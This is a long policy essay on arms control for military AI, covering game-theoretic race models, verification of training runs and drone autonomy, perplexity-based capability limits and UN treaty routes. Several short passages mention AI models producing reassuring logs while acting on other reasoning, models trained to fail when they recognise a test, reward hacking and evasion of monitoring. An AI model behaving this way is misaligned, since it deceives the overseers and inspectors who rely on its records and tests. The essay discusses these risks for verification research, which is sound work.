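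The two-state model supports a stronger version of the objection, in which making a race safer also makes it faster. Even when a capability is certain to be feasible, an expected accident loss above 40 can sustain a joint halt. Suppose the loss is 45, and hotlines and rules of conduct reduce it to 25. Racing alone is then worth 15, and the joint halt collapses because the measures have removed the fear of accidents that held both states back.

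The same model also supports a reply to this objection. If the expected loss from accidents is only 25 without any measures, both states will race anyway, and each can expect −65. Measures that cut the loss to 10 raise this to −50 without drawing either state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The objection is therefore strongest where fear of accidents is the main thing restraining a government. There is little sign that this fear restrains the American or Chinese government today, since both are expanding their military AI while they negotiate about incidents, so the reply is more convincing in their case.

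Lonergan's distinction supports the same conclusion. Confidence-building measures are meant to prevent a war that neither side wants, so it is fair to judge them by whether they reduce accidents and misunderstandings, not by how many weapons they stop. The American and Chinese measures on AI have no record yet to judge. Governments that want to avoid limits can also misuse such measures, for example by citing a hotline as proof that they are managing the danger.

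China has an objection to rules for safer encounters that the Soviet Union had less reason to make. Both Cold War navies operated all over the world and met on roughly equal terms, but most encounters between American and Chinese forces happen near China, which wants the Americans to leave. Chinese critics have compared such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. Rules of conduct work poorly when one side thinks that some risk helps it. The United States and China agreed on rules in 2014 and 2015, but the Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

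Some supporters hope confidence-building will do more than improve safety. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows for now, but that dialogue could help both governments understand the dangers of advanced AI. Confidence-building has helped lead to arms limits before. In 1975, European and North American states agreed in Helsinki to give notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. Fifteen years later, NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting their tanks and artillery in Europe, though Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to cut Soviet forces probably did more to bring it about than the notices did.

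## Compliance verification: what an inspector could check

Inspectors under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe could visit a military base and count its tanks. A rule on military AI would also have to cover something outsiders can check. It could ban drones with a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, which an inspector can find by opening the drone. It could also limit the large training runs that build AI models from data, since these use enough electricity to show up on a meter. A rule on software modes, such as requiring one in which an operator confirms each strike, would be harder to check because a mode has no outward sign. Rules on how forces use a weapon in each attack would also be harder to check, because the evidence is often only in the records of the force that carried it out.

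### Why a weapon's autonomy is hard to inspect

Suppose two navies agree that a person must confirm every attack by an armed drone boat. An inspector boards one of the boats, finds a working radio link and watches an operator approve a shot at a target barge. The inspection shows only how one boat behaved that afternoon, and a software update could remove the confirmation step from the whole fleet within an hour of the inspector's departure.

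A navy could let inspectors record a hash of its software, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. At the next visit, they could check that its boats still carry the approved version. But the navy might keep another version ashore and load it at the start of a war. Inspectors would also have to read the code to decide whether the approved version obeys the rule, and an enemy who learned from that code how the boats recognise ships could work out how to hide from them.

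Hardware is harder to change than software, so a boat whose computer is too weak to recognise ships cannot become autonomous through an update alone. But many drones need a powerful computer for other work, such as avoiding obstacles, and the same chip can recognise a ship. A treaty could instead require a firing circuit that works only after an operator sends a coded signal, much as many American nuclear weapons need a code before anyone can set them off. Inspectors could examine the circuit, although a small device hidden elsewhere on the boat might supply the code.

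### Why large training runs leave more evidence

Developers spend months training the most advanced general-purpose models on thousands of specialised chips. The chips come from a few factories, fill large buildings and need a great deal of power and cooling. By contrast, an engineer with a desktop computer needs a few days to train a small model that recognises tanks in drone video.

The usual measure of a training run's size is compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many far fewer. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 of them for 90 days. A run a tenth as large would need about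 3,200 for the same period.

But a limit set too high would miss important models. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below that threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art.

Any fixed limit also weakens over time, because chips get faster and engineers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that such a limit can hold indefinitely. They suggest using verification to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will eventually spread.

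Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. The same chips might translate documents in the morning and train a military model at night. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for governments that want to curb a costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors would need evidence about the computation itself.

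### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both would benefit and inspectors could catch cheating, because inspections can reveal too much. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The chance of detection has to be high enough to deter cheating, and it has to be higher when the first state could arm quickly or gain a lot by doing so. But the inspectors must not learn so much of military value that their own government would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements, so no agreement is possible.

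In the model, if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The agreement would never require certain detection. The other information an inspector would see therefore matters more than how badly a state wants the weapon.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. His obstruction kept other governments suspicious and contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful limits covered only large warships, which foreign spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons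 that each superpower could monitor from outside. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are so hard to satisfy because they demand inspections that the other side cannot safely accept.

The paper also compares two possible nuclear bans, one on producing bomb material and one on assembling weapons. Bomb material is made slowly in a few large plants, so inspectors can monitor production without visiting military bases. Assembly is quick, small-scale work that could go on at many bases. Large training runs are more like producing bomb material, and loading attack software onto drones is more like assembling weapons. To check the software, inspectors would need to visit bases often and at short notice, where they could also learn about ammunition stocks, radio equipment and the condition of other weapons.

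A commercial data centre contains fewer military secrets, but it also contains model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied them would have the model without the cost of training it. The trade-off becomes severe again if an intelligence agency uses the same building, or if a military trains its models in its own data centre.

### Six layers of evidence about a data centre

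Baker and colleagues propose methods that would let inspectors check a computation without seeing the secrets in it. A state would declare its large groups of AI chips and what they were used for. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that no other large group of chips existed. A state that wanted to cheat would target the check that was easiest to evade, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check. The researchers describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four checks.

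Security features built into the chips would give inspectors the fullest view of how the chips are used. A chip with "secure boot" starts only with approved system software, which could then produce a signed record of every job the chip runs. A stricter version would refuse to run jobs that break the rules. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of a related feature, confidential computing, which can let an outsider run tests on a model without being able to copy it. But hackers and researchers have often defeated such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. If the security of the chips now in data centres proved too weak, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

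Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. A secure computer would compare the sample with the traffic that the declared job should produce, so a secret training run would show up as unexplained traffic. Inspectors would need to install the taps inside the data centre, and both governments would have to examine the devices first, because a tap could also be used for spying. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but they don't yet know how to analyse the samples reliably.

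Sensors could measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If a declared job should draw 10 megawatts and the meter shows 15, the chips are probably doing something else too. A meter cannot identify a job, so inspectors would also rerun random pieces of the declared training on a small "trusted cluster" of computers and check that the results roughly matched. The inspecting side would supply and guard the chips, while the inspected side would control everything that left the room, perhaps allowing out only a pass or a fail. This arrangement is meant to avoid the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. But a cheat might invent training data that passes the rerun, and a small violation could fall within the meter's margin of error.

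Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence all rely on people. Whistleblower programmes need protected channels through which staff can report violations, and interviews need access to the staff themselves. Both could start soon because they require no new technology. Their success would depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. One insider can reveal a great deal, but inspectors may have to wait a long time for one to come forward. National intelligence needs no permission from the inspected state, but a government that relies on spies or intercepted messages may be unable to share its proof.

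Devices installed in declared data centres would not detect a secret data centre. To find secret sites, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction. They identified a plausible answer to every technical problem they found, but expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Most of the work on their six verification layers is still at the research stage, and only the layers that rely on people are close to ready.

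### Finding chips and limiting what they can do

Inspectors could use simpler tools if governments gave them more access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

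An inspector could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server at a known location would send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two thousandths of a second cannot have come from more than 300 kilometres away. This requires chips with better protection than today's, since anyone who extracted the secret signing key could send replies from elsewhere.

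Another proposal restricts the connections between chips. Training spreads one job over thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model that only answers questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but allow each group only a very slow connection to the outside. The chips could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising because engineers could do it with minor changes to existing equipment and inspectors would not have to read any code. The restriction would not stop an armed force from using a model it had already trained.

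They also considered attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to check its work, and estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years. To test a finished model, inspectors would have to confirm that it was the one in use and not a weaker substitute, which confidential computing might help with. Most of the mechanisms still needed years of research, so their optimism depends on governments badly wanting an agreement and accepting intrusive visits in the meantime.

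### What would work for small models on drones

The methods for data centres were mostly designed for rivals who need thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale AI from most of their analysis but note that such systems may often be enough for narrow military uses. The table applies the methods to a drone's targeting software and adds two that only make sense for weapons.

| Method | Large training run | Small model on a drone |
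|---|---|---|
| Counting chips or weapons | Useful now | Can limit numbers of large drones, but not their autonomy |
| Signed records made by chips | Promising, not yet secure | Possible only if every drone carries a secure chip |
| Network taps, power meters and slow connections | Promising, little tested | No use, because training is too small |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Useful now, uncertain | Weaker, because fewer people need to know |
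| Examining captured weapons | No use | Useful in war, but too late to prevent deployment |
| Records of each attack | No use | Useful afterwards, if the records are genuine |

With records of each attack, inspectors could verify how a force used a weapon without judging what the weapon could do. In 2013 two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed that states record what the operator saw and ordered before every attack. To protect its secrets, a state would keep the record and give an international body only a hash of it. If another government later asked about an attack, the state would have to produce a record that matched the hash.

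Suppose a drone boat sinks a patrol vessel. The navy stores the video, the operator's command and the time, and deposits a hash of this file before it knows whether anyone will complain. If investigators ask for the file a year later, the navy cannot give them a rewritten one, because the hash would no longer match. It also cannot easily leave the attack out, because the victim knows it took place and a missing hash would be suspicious.

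A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since it was deposited, but not that the record was true to begin with. A program could issue the approval and enter an officer's name. Investigators could look for approvals that came faster than a person can react, or for one officer who apparently approved forty strikes in a minute, but programmers could add realistic delays. With small drones, jamming can also cut the link needed to send the record, and the explosion destroys any copy on board.

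In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that there is not yet an accepted way to verify what a military AI model will do. They contrast this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether a model would escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, also warn that an advanced model might produce reassuring logs while acting on different reasoning. A separate device should therefore keep the record of an attack.

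Among other research, they recommend testing whether compute limits would work for military AI alone, where they expect compute to be more closely related to danger than in civilian AI. That might be true of large models that plan operations or look for flaws in networks, but it seems unlikely for drones, since a small model can be enough to find and kill someone.

### How likely detection has to be

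In the two-state model, a joint halt collapses when both states know that a capability is feasible (p = 1), because a state that races against a halting rival can expect a payoff of 40. The threat of detection can make the halt stable again. Suppose one state races in secret, and d is the chance that the other finds out in time to resume on equal terms. The secret racer gets 40 if the other state doesn't find out in time, and −40 if it does, because both then race. The expected payoff from cheating is 40(1 − d) − 40d, or 40 − 80d. A state that keeps the halt gets 0, so the halt holds if d exceeds one half.

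Inspectors can therefore miss cheating quite often and still deter it, and they can miss it even more often when the capability is doubtful. The chance of detection, d, must exceed 0.75 − 0.25/p, which is 0.25 when p is 0.5. A convincing test of a new weapon would raise p to 1 and double the chance of detection that an existing halt needs, even if the inspections stayed the same. Penalties reduce the chance of detection needed. If other countries imposed sanctions that lowered a detected cheat's payoff by 40, one third would be enough at p = 1.

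A halt that passes this threshold still requires some trust, because a state that complies while its rival cheats may lose 100. Better inspections reduce the trust needed. At p = 1 and a detection chance of 0.6, a state does better by complying only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to comply. If the detection chance rises to 0.8, a one-in-three likelihood is enough.

Several weak methods can together pass the threshold. A method that detects cheating 30% of the time falls well short, but two independent methods of that kind would detect it 51% of the time, and three would detect it 66% of the time. But the methods have to fail for different reasons. The meters, taps and chip records at declared data centres would all miss a secret one, so adding more equipment at the declared sites would not help to find it.

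### Late detection and false alarms

Detection deters cheating less if it comes late. The table uses the invented success rate from earlier, 0.2 a year for each racing state, and assumes that p is 1.

| Time before the rival resumes | Cheat's chance of being first | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 59% | 61% |
| 2 years | 66% | 75% |
| 3 years | 73% | 91% |
| 4 years | 78% | Even certainty is not enough |

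If detection takes longer than about three and a half years, a state gains by cheating even if it is sure that its rival will eventually find out. In a faster race, with a success rate of 0.8 a year, inspectors would have only about ten months, and a large training run alone can take several months.

Real rivals also do not start level. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American advances. If military models had a similar gap, which is uncertain, a Chinese government that took a year to discover American cheating would be about a year and a half behind. An American government that took a year to discover Chinese cheating might have fallen behind, though probably not by much, since Chinese engineers would have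 had no new American models to learn from. China therefore needs earlier warning than the United States does, and has more reason to demand intrusive inspections.

Detection has sometimes taken far longer than the model allows. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a large secret weapons programme. Western governments got their first detailed insider account when a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Fujimoto and Benz attribute the convention's lack of verification to the mixture of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the civilian uses of biology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly.

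Inspectors can also accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring may miss cheating but never produces a false alarm. Power meters and interviews will not be so reliable. Suppose that each year inspections flag 80% of cheating states and 10% of honest ones, and that a state has a 5% chance of cheating. An alarm would be right only about 30% of the time. If two honest states agreed to a halt that any alarm would end, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting five years.

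False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that may face an accusation anyway has less to gain from honesty. If an honest state has a 10% chance of setting off a race through a false alarm, the detection chance needed to deter cheating at p = 1 rises from 50% to 55%. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they would then miss more cheating.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspecting side with ambiguous evidence could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks there, ask for a temporary shutdown of the chips or impose a partial penalty. All this takes time, which helps a state that is cheating. An early temporary shutdown seems the best compromise, since it stops the suspected work during the investigation and only delays an honest state's work. Armed forces could not do the same with weapons they were using in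 a war.

### What a capability limit could be measured in

A cap on compute limits a model's capabilities only indirectly. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits tied more closely to capability. They called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They favoured perplexity as the main yardstick, alongside other tests. They were concerned with superintelligence in general and not with weapons, but a treaty on military models would also need a yardstick.

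Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 0.69. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Pachocki reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, measured mainly on OpenAI's own code. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

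thezvi quotes an employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, who considers this yardstick much better than compute alone because a large part of recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer who found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips could stay under a compute cap, but the model's loss would be unchanged.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. The table gives the figures for four OpenAI models from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's internal index, and higher is better.

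| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Scores on the index also rose from 130 to 140 across three Claude models with almost the same loss. Pachocki had conceded that perplexity misses advances of this kind. Kaplan further objects that a cap on loss would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the task its developers intended.

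Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would spot this trick immediately but might miss a subtler one without reading the training code and data. They also worry about an "overhang", in which researchers keep discovering better training methods while the limit is in force. A state that then broke the agreement could use all of these methods at once and catch up quickly, leaving its rival little time to respond. They would still support a perplexity limit with a reasonable independent judge, as a first standard that developers could improve.

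Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor the systems to get as much attention as performance. For military AI, tests of finished models would come closest to measuring what rivals fear. Inspectors might measure how often a model breaks into a copy of a defended network. But a government could train its model to fail when it recognises the test, and a list of the networks the model can break into would help an attacker.

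None of these yardsticks suits a drone that needs only a small model. For such weapons, states could set numerical values for the limits on area and operating time that the ICRC wants in a treaty, and cap how many attacks one human approval may cover. A commander can understand a limit of thirty minutes, ten square kilometres and one target more easily than a loss of 0.7. Inspectors would still have to rely on the force's own records to check compliance.

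IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would verify that developers had met the conditions for passing a limit. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies. A report by an auditor that American companies trust, like METR's assessment of Anthropic, might not convince the Chinese government, and the Pentagon would be just as unlikely to accept an auditor chosen in Beijing.

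## What international bodies can do beyond calling for restraint

International bodies could try to provide an auditor that both Beijing and Washington would trust, since none exists yet. They also have other tools that go further than calling for restraint. Their tools differ mostly in whose consent they need. A panel of scientists can publish a finding even if every great power dislikes it, but inspectors need a government's permission to enter its military bases.

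### Assessments, reports and legal opinions

WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that the UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to set up a global forum on AI and an independent panel of experts. The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise research for governments without recommending policies. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, although the United States voted against. The panel issued a preliminary report before the forum first met in Geneva in July. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that on 21 September the panel released a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control.

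Shared assessments could change the expectations on which the two-state model depends. If a trusted panel found that nobody could yet use AI to track submarines reliably, governments might keep their estimates of p, the probability that the capability is feasible, too low to justify pursuing it. The opposite finding would raise p for every government at the same time. The UN panel can't currently publish either finding because the Assembly limited its mandate to non-military AI. A majority could widen the mandate, but armed forces would still keep their test results secret. The panel is most useful where civilian evidence is also relevant to weapons, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

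The General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq had bought a large arsenal and invaded Kuwait. Each year the UN asks governments to voluntarily report their exports and imports of tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other large weapons. Anyone can compare the exporter's figure with the importer's. The aircraft category includes armed drones, but a government does not have to say what a drone can do without its pilot.

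States could add that information, along with the number of new weapons their lawyers have reviewed. This would take little effort and would get armies used to answering questions about autonomy. But two countries' reports can be checked against each other only for trade, and a country that writes its own targeting software has no trading partner whose report could contradict it. Participation has also fallen, from more than 120 governments in the register's best years, around 2001, to far fewer recently. China stopped reporting for almost a decade because the United States had listed US arms sales to Taiwan.

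The International Court of Justice could say what existing law requires of military AI. Under Article 96 of the Charter, the UN General Assembly may ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and no state can veto the request. In 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. The judges answered in 1996 that their use would generally violate humanitarian law, but that they could not decide about an extreme case in which a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this passage, which was adopted on the president's casting vote. No nuclear-armed state gave up its weapons as a result of the opinion.

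A request for an advisory opinion on autonomous weapons might ask the International Court of Justice whether humanitarian law requires a person to approve each target, or at least be able to call off an attack. The opinion would not bind states, but it would be awkward for Russia in particular if the Court found that human approval is required. Russia argues that no new treaty is necessary because existing law is enough, so it could not easily dismiss the Court's reading of that law as a rule it had never accepted.

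Asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion could also backfire. In 1996 its judges found, by eleven votes to three, that international law contained no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. If they found the same about autonomous weapons, arms manufacturers would quote the opinion for decades. Even a favourable opinion would mostly concern the weapons' use, so engineers could keep developing them.

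### Treaties inside and outside the CCW

A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could name particular weapons and set conditions for their use. But any party to the convention can block the protocol's adoption, and parties that allow it to be adopted can still decline to join it.

Governments can also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did on landmines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict mines but not to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria drafted the text. The final conference, in Oslo, could make decisions by a two-thirds vote, and the states there refused American demands for exceptions, including one for Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

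The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when a few states block consensus elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Five days later its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The 163 states that voted in October 2026 for negotiations on autonomous weapons could try this if the CCW fails, though other states would not have to join the resulting treaty.

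Austria's chief disarmament diplomat, Alexander Kmentt, told the Arms Control Association in 2024 that the CCW's experts should start negotiating a treaty as soon as possible, while other forums, such as the General Assembly, built momentum for regulation. A credible threat to negotiate elsewhere may also be the best way to get concessions in the CCW, since a state that blocks every text there loses its influence once the others leave.

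### What the landmine and cluster-munition treaties changed

Critics may object that such a treaty would be worthless without the United States, Russia and China. None of the three has joined the Ottawa treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, or the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which does the same for bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives.

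Members of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions mostly kept their promises. They destroyed more than 55 million mines and, by the end of 2023, all of their declared cluster munitions, nearly 1.5 million. Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners, recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The figure was above 6,000 again in 2024, mainly because of wars in which at least one side was not bound by the treaties or ignored them.

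The treaties influenced some non-members too. The United States has not made anti-personnel mines since 1997, and it removed those it had stored in Norway, a member of the mine treaty. International trade in these mines almost ended. In 2008, weeks after other governments agreed on the cluster convention, the Pentagon promised to stop using most of its older cluster munitions within ten years. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, complaining that the political climate made sales difficult.

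Treaties account for only part of the progress against landmines, because the campaign against them was affecting governments before there was a treaty to join. The United States banned mine exports in 1992, and China and Russia also restricted theirs before the Ottawa conference. About a dozen countries still make mines or reserve the right to.

Non-members also returned to these weapons when they needed them. The Pentagon dropped its promise on cluster munitions in 2017, shortly before the deadline. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and mines in 2024, and in December 2025 Hegseth rescinded a policy limiting American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. The treaties made the weapons embarrassing to buy and sell in peacetime, but did little to restrain non-members that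 were fighting a major war or arming a country in one.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was using freely. Poland, Finland and Lithuania planned to make mines again.

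Under the landmine treaty, a withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, but a state at war remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, and other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

These departures are good evidence for part of the critics' claim. States kept to the landmine treaty even though an armed neighbour had not joined it, but once they came to expect an attack from that neighbour, several withdrew within a year. This suggests that a treaty of this kind is weakest where war is most likely. The withdrawals do not yet amount to a collapse, because about 160 states, including most of NATO, remain in the treaty.

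Autonomous weapons would be easier to readopt than landmines. Finland had destroyed about a million mines and had to rebuild its production, but an army that had added a required approval step to its drones could remove it with a software update on the day its withdrawal took effect. Governments might be more willing to join a treaty they could leave so easily, but their neighbours would have less reason to rely on their promise. The six months' notice would then be the most valuable part of the treaty for those neighbours, because they could use the time to prepare.

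### A treaty of the willing or talks with every power

Supporters of a treaty of the willing can point out that Russia may reject even a weak text in Geneva. Governments that negotiate without the great powers can write clear prohibitions, because nobody with a large weapons programme is there to remove them. They can put the rules into their own criminal law and buy only weapons that comply. The great powers may join later, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020 after abstaining in 2013, and as France and China did with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 after staying out for more than twenty years. A treaty also protects people even if the great powers never join, because most governments that might turn autonomous weapons on their own citizens or a weaker neighbour are not great powers.

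The effect on manufacturers would probably be smaller than with mines. Suppose a company sells 1,000 drones a year, 600 of them to treaty members. If autonomy required different hardware, the company might offer only a version that needs an operator's approval, to avoid running two production lines. Because the difference is in software, it can sell everyone the same drone and send non-members a different program at almost no cost. Treaty members would therefore have to stop their own companies from writing that program for any customer. The landmine treaty similarly forbids members to help anyone do what it bans.

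The history of cluster munitions also supports the case for keeping the major powers in negotiations. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel were willing to consider a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted the rest. States outside the 2008 convention held an estimated 85–90% of the world's stocks. About fifty governments, most of them members of the convention, opposed the draft because it would have made newer cluster munitions look legitimate, and the talks collapsed. Russia and the United States kept their stocks, and some of those weapons were later used in Ukraine.

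This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for mines, because a country that gives up autonomous weapons may still face them unless its likely enemy joins the same treaty. The CCW has also produced such a rule before, its ban on blinding lasers, which China, Russia and the United States all accepted.

That success was possible because few armies wanted the weapon. The American government now opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, and Russia has contested even procedural matters, so campaigners have no equivalent of the 2011 draft to reject. If a similar draft appeared, such as a modest ban on machines that select people as targets, the willing states would be wise to accept it and keep their stricter rules among themselves. Until then, waiting for the major powers to agree mostly gives them more time to finish developing the weapons.

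A treaty among willing states therefore has some value, but it would be a poor way to stop an arms race. In the model, lost exports and public criticism are a penalty for racing. Once a capability has been shown to work, the penalty must exceed 40, twice the cost of the whole programme, to give a state reason to halt when its rival does. If countries such as Austria, Mexico and New Zealand refused to buy, the penalty for the United States or China would fall far short of 40. Their refusal might be enough to stop a middle-sized exporter that wants to sell to Europe and has no urgent need for the weapon itself.

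### Binding measures by the Security Council

The Security Council could bind even states that had refused a treaty, unless a permanent member vetoed the measure. Before the Council's September 2026 meeting on AI, a European diplomat said the subject was clearly within its mandate because interacting algorithms might one day trigger a war. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* quotes the diplomat.

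The UN Security Council first met on AI in 2023 and met on it again in 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, said the Council could promote safeguards to keep human agency in military uses of AI, WSOC-TV reports. But members have struggled to agree even on a common text. When Slovenia proposed a joint statement on AI and peace at the end of 2025, only three other members supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Guterres told ministers in May 2026 that geopolitical divisions often paralyse the Council, according to the United Nations' *Amid Relentless Conflict, Crisis, UN Remains Beacon of Hope*.

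The permanent members of the UN Security Council agree more easily on disarming others than on disarming themselves. In 2004 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It also covers missiles and unmanned systems built to deliver such weapons. A similar measure on AI might require states to punish anyone who supplies armed groups with autonomous attack drones, or with AI models stripped of the safeguards that stop them from helping with hacking.

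All five permanent members have reason to want this measure, which would not limit their own forces. But it would be hard to enforce, since armed groups can buy small drones in shops and download capable AI models. A government that arms such groups, as several do, would dispute the definition of terrorism to protect itself. The measure also would not change the competition between the great powers.

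### An inspection agency

Many proposals for controlling AI are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and inspects nuclear material. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the agency check that none of their nuclear material goes into bombs, and they get help with civilian nuclear technology in return.

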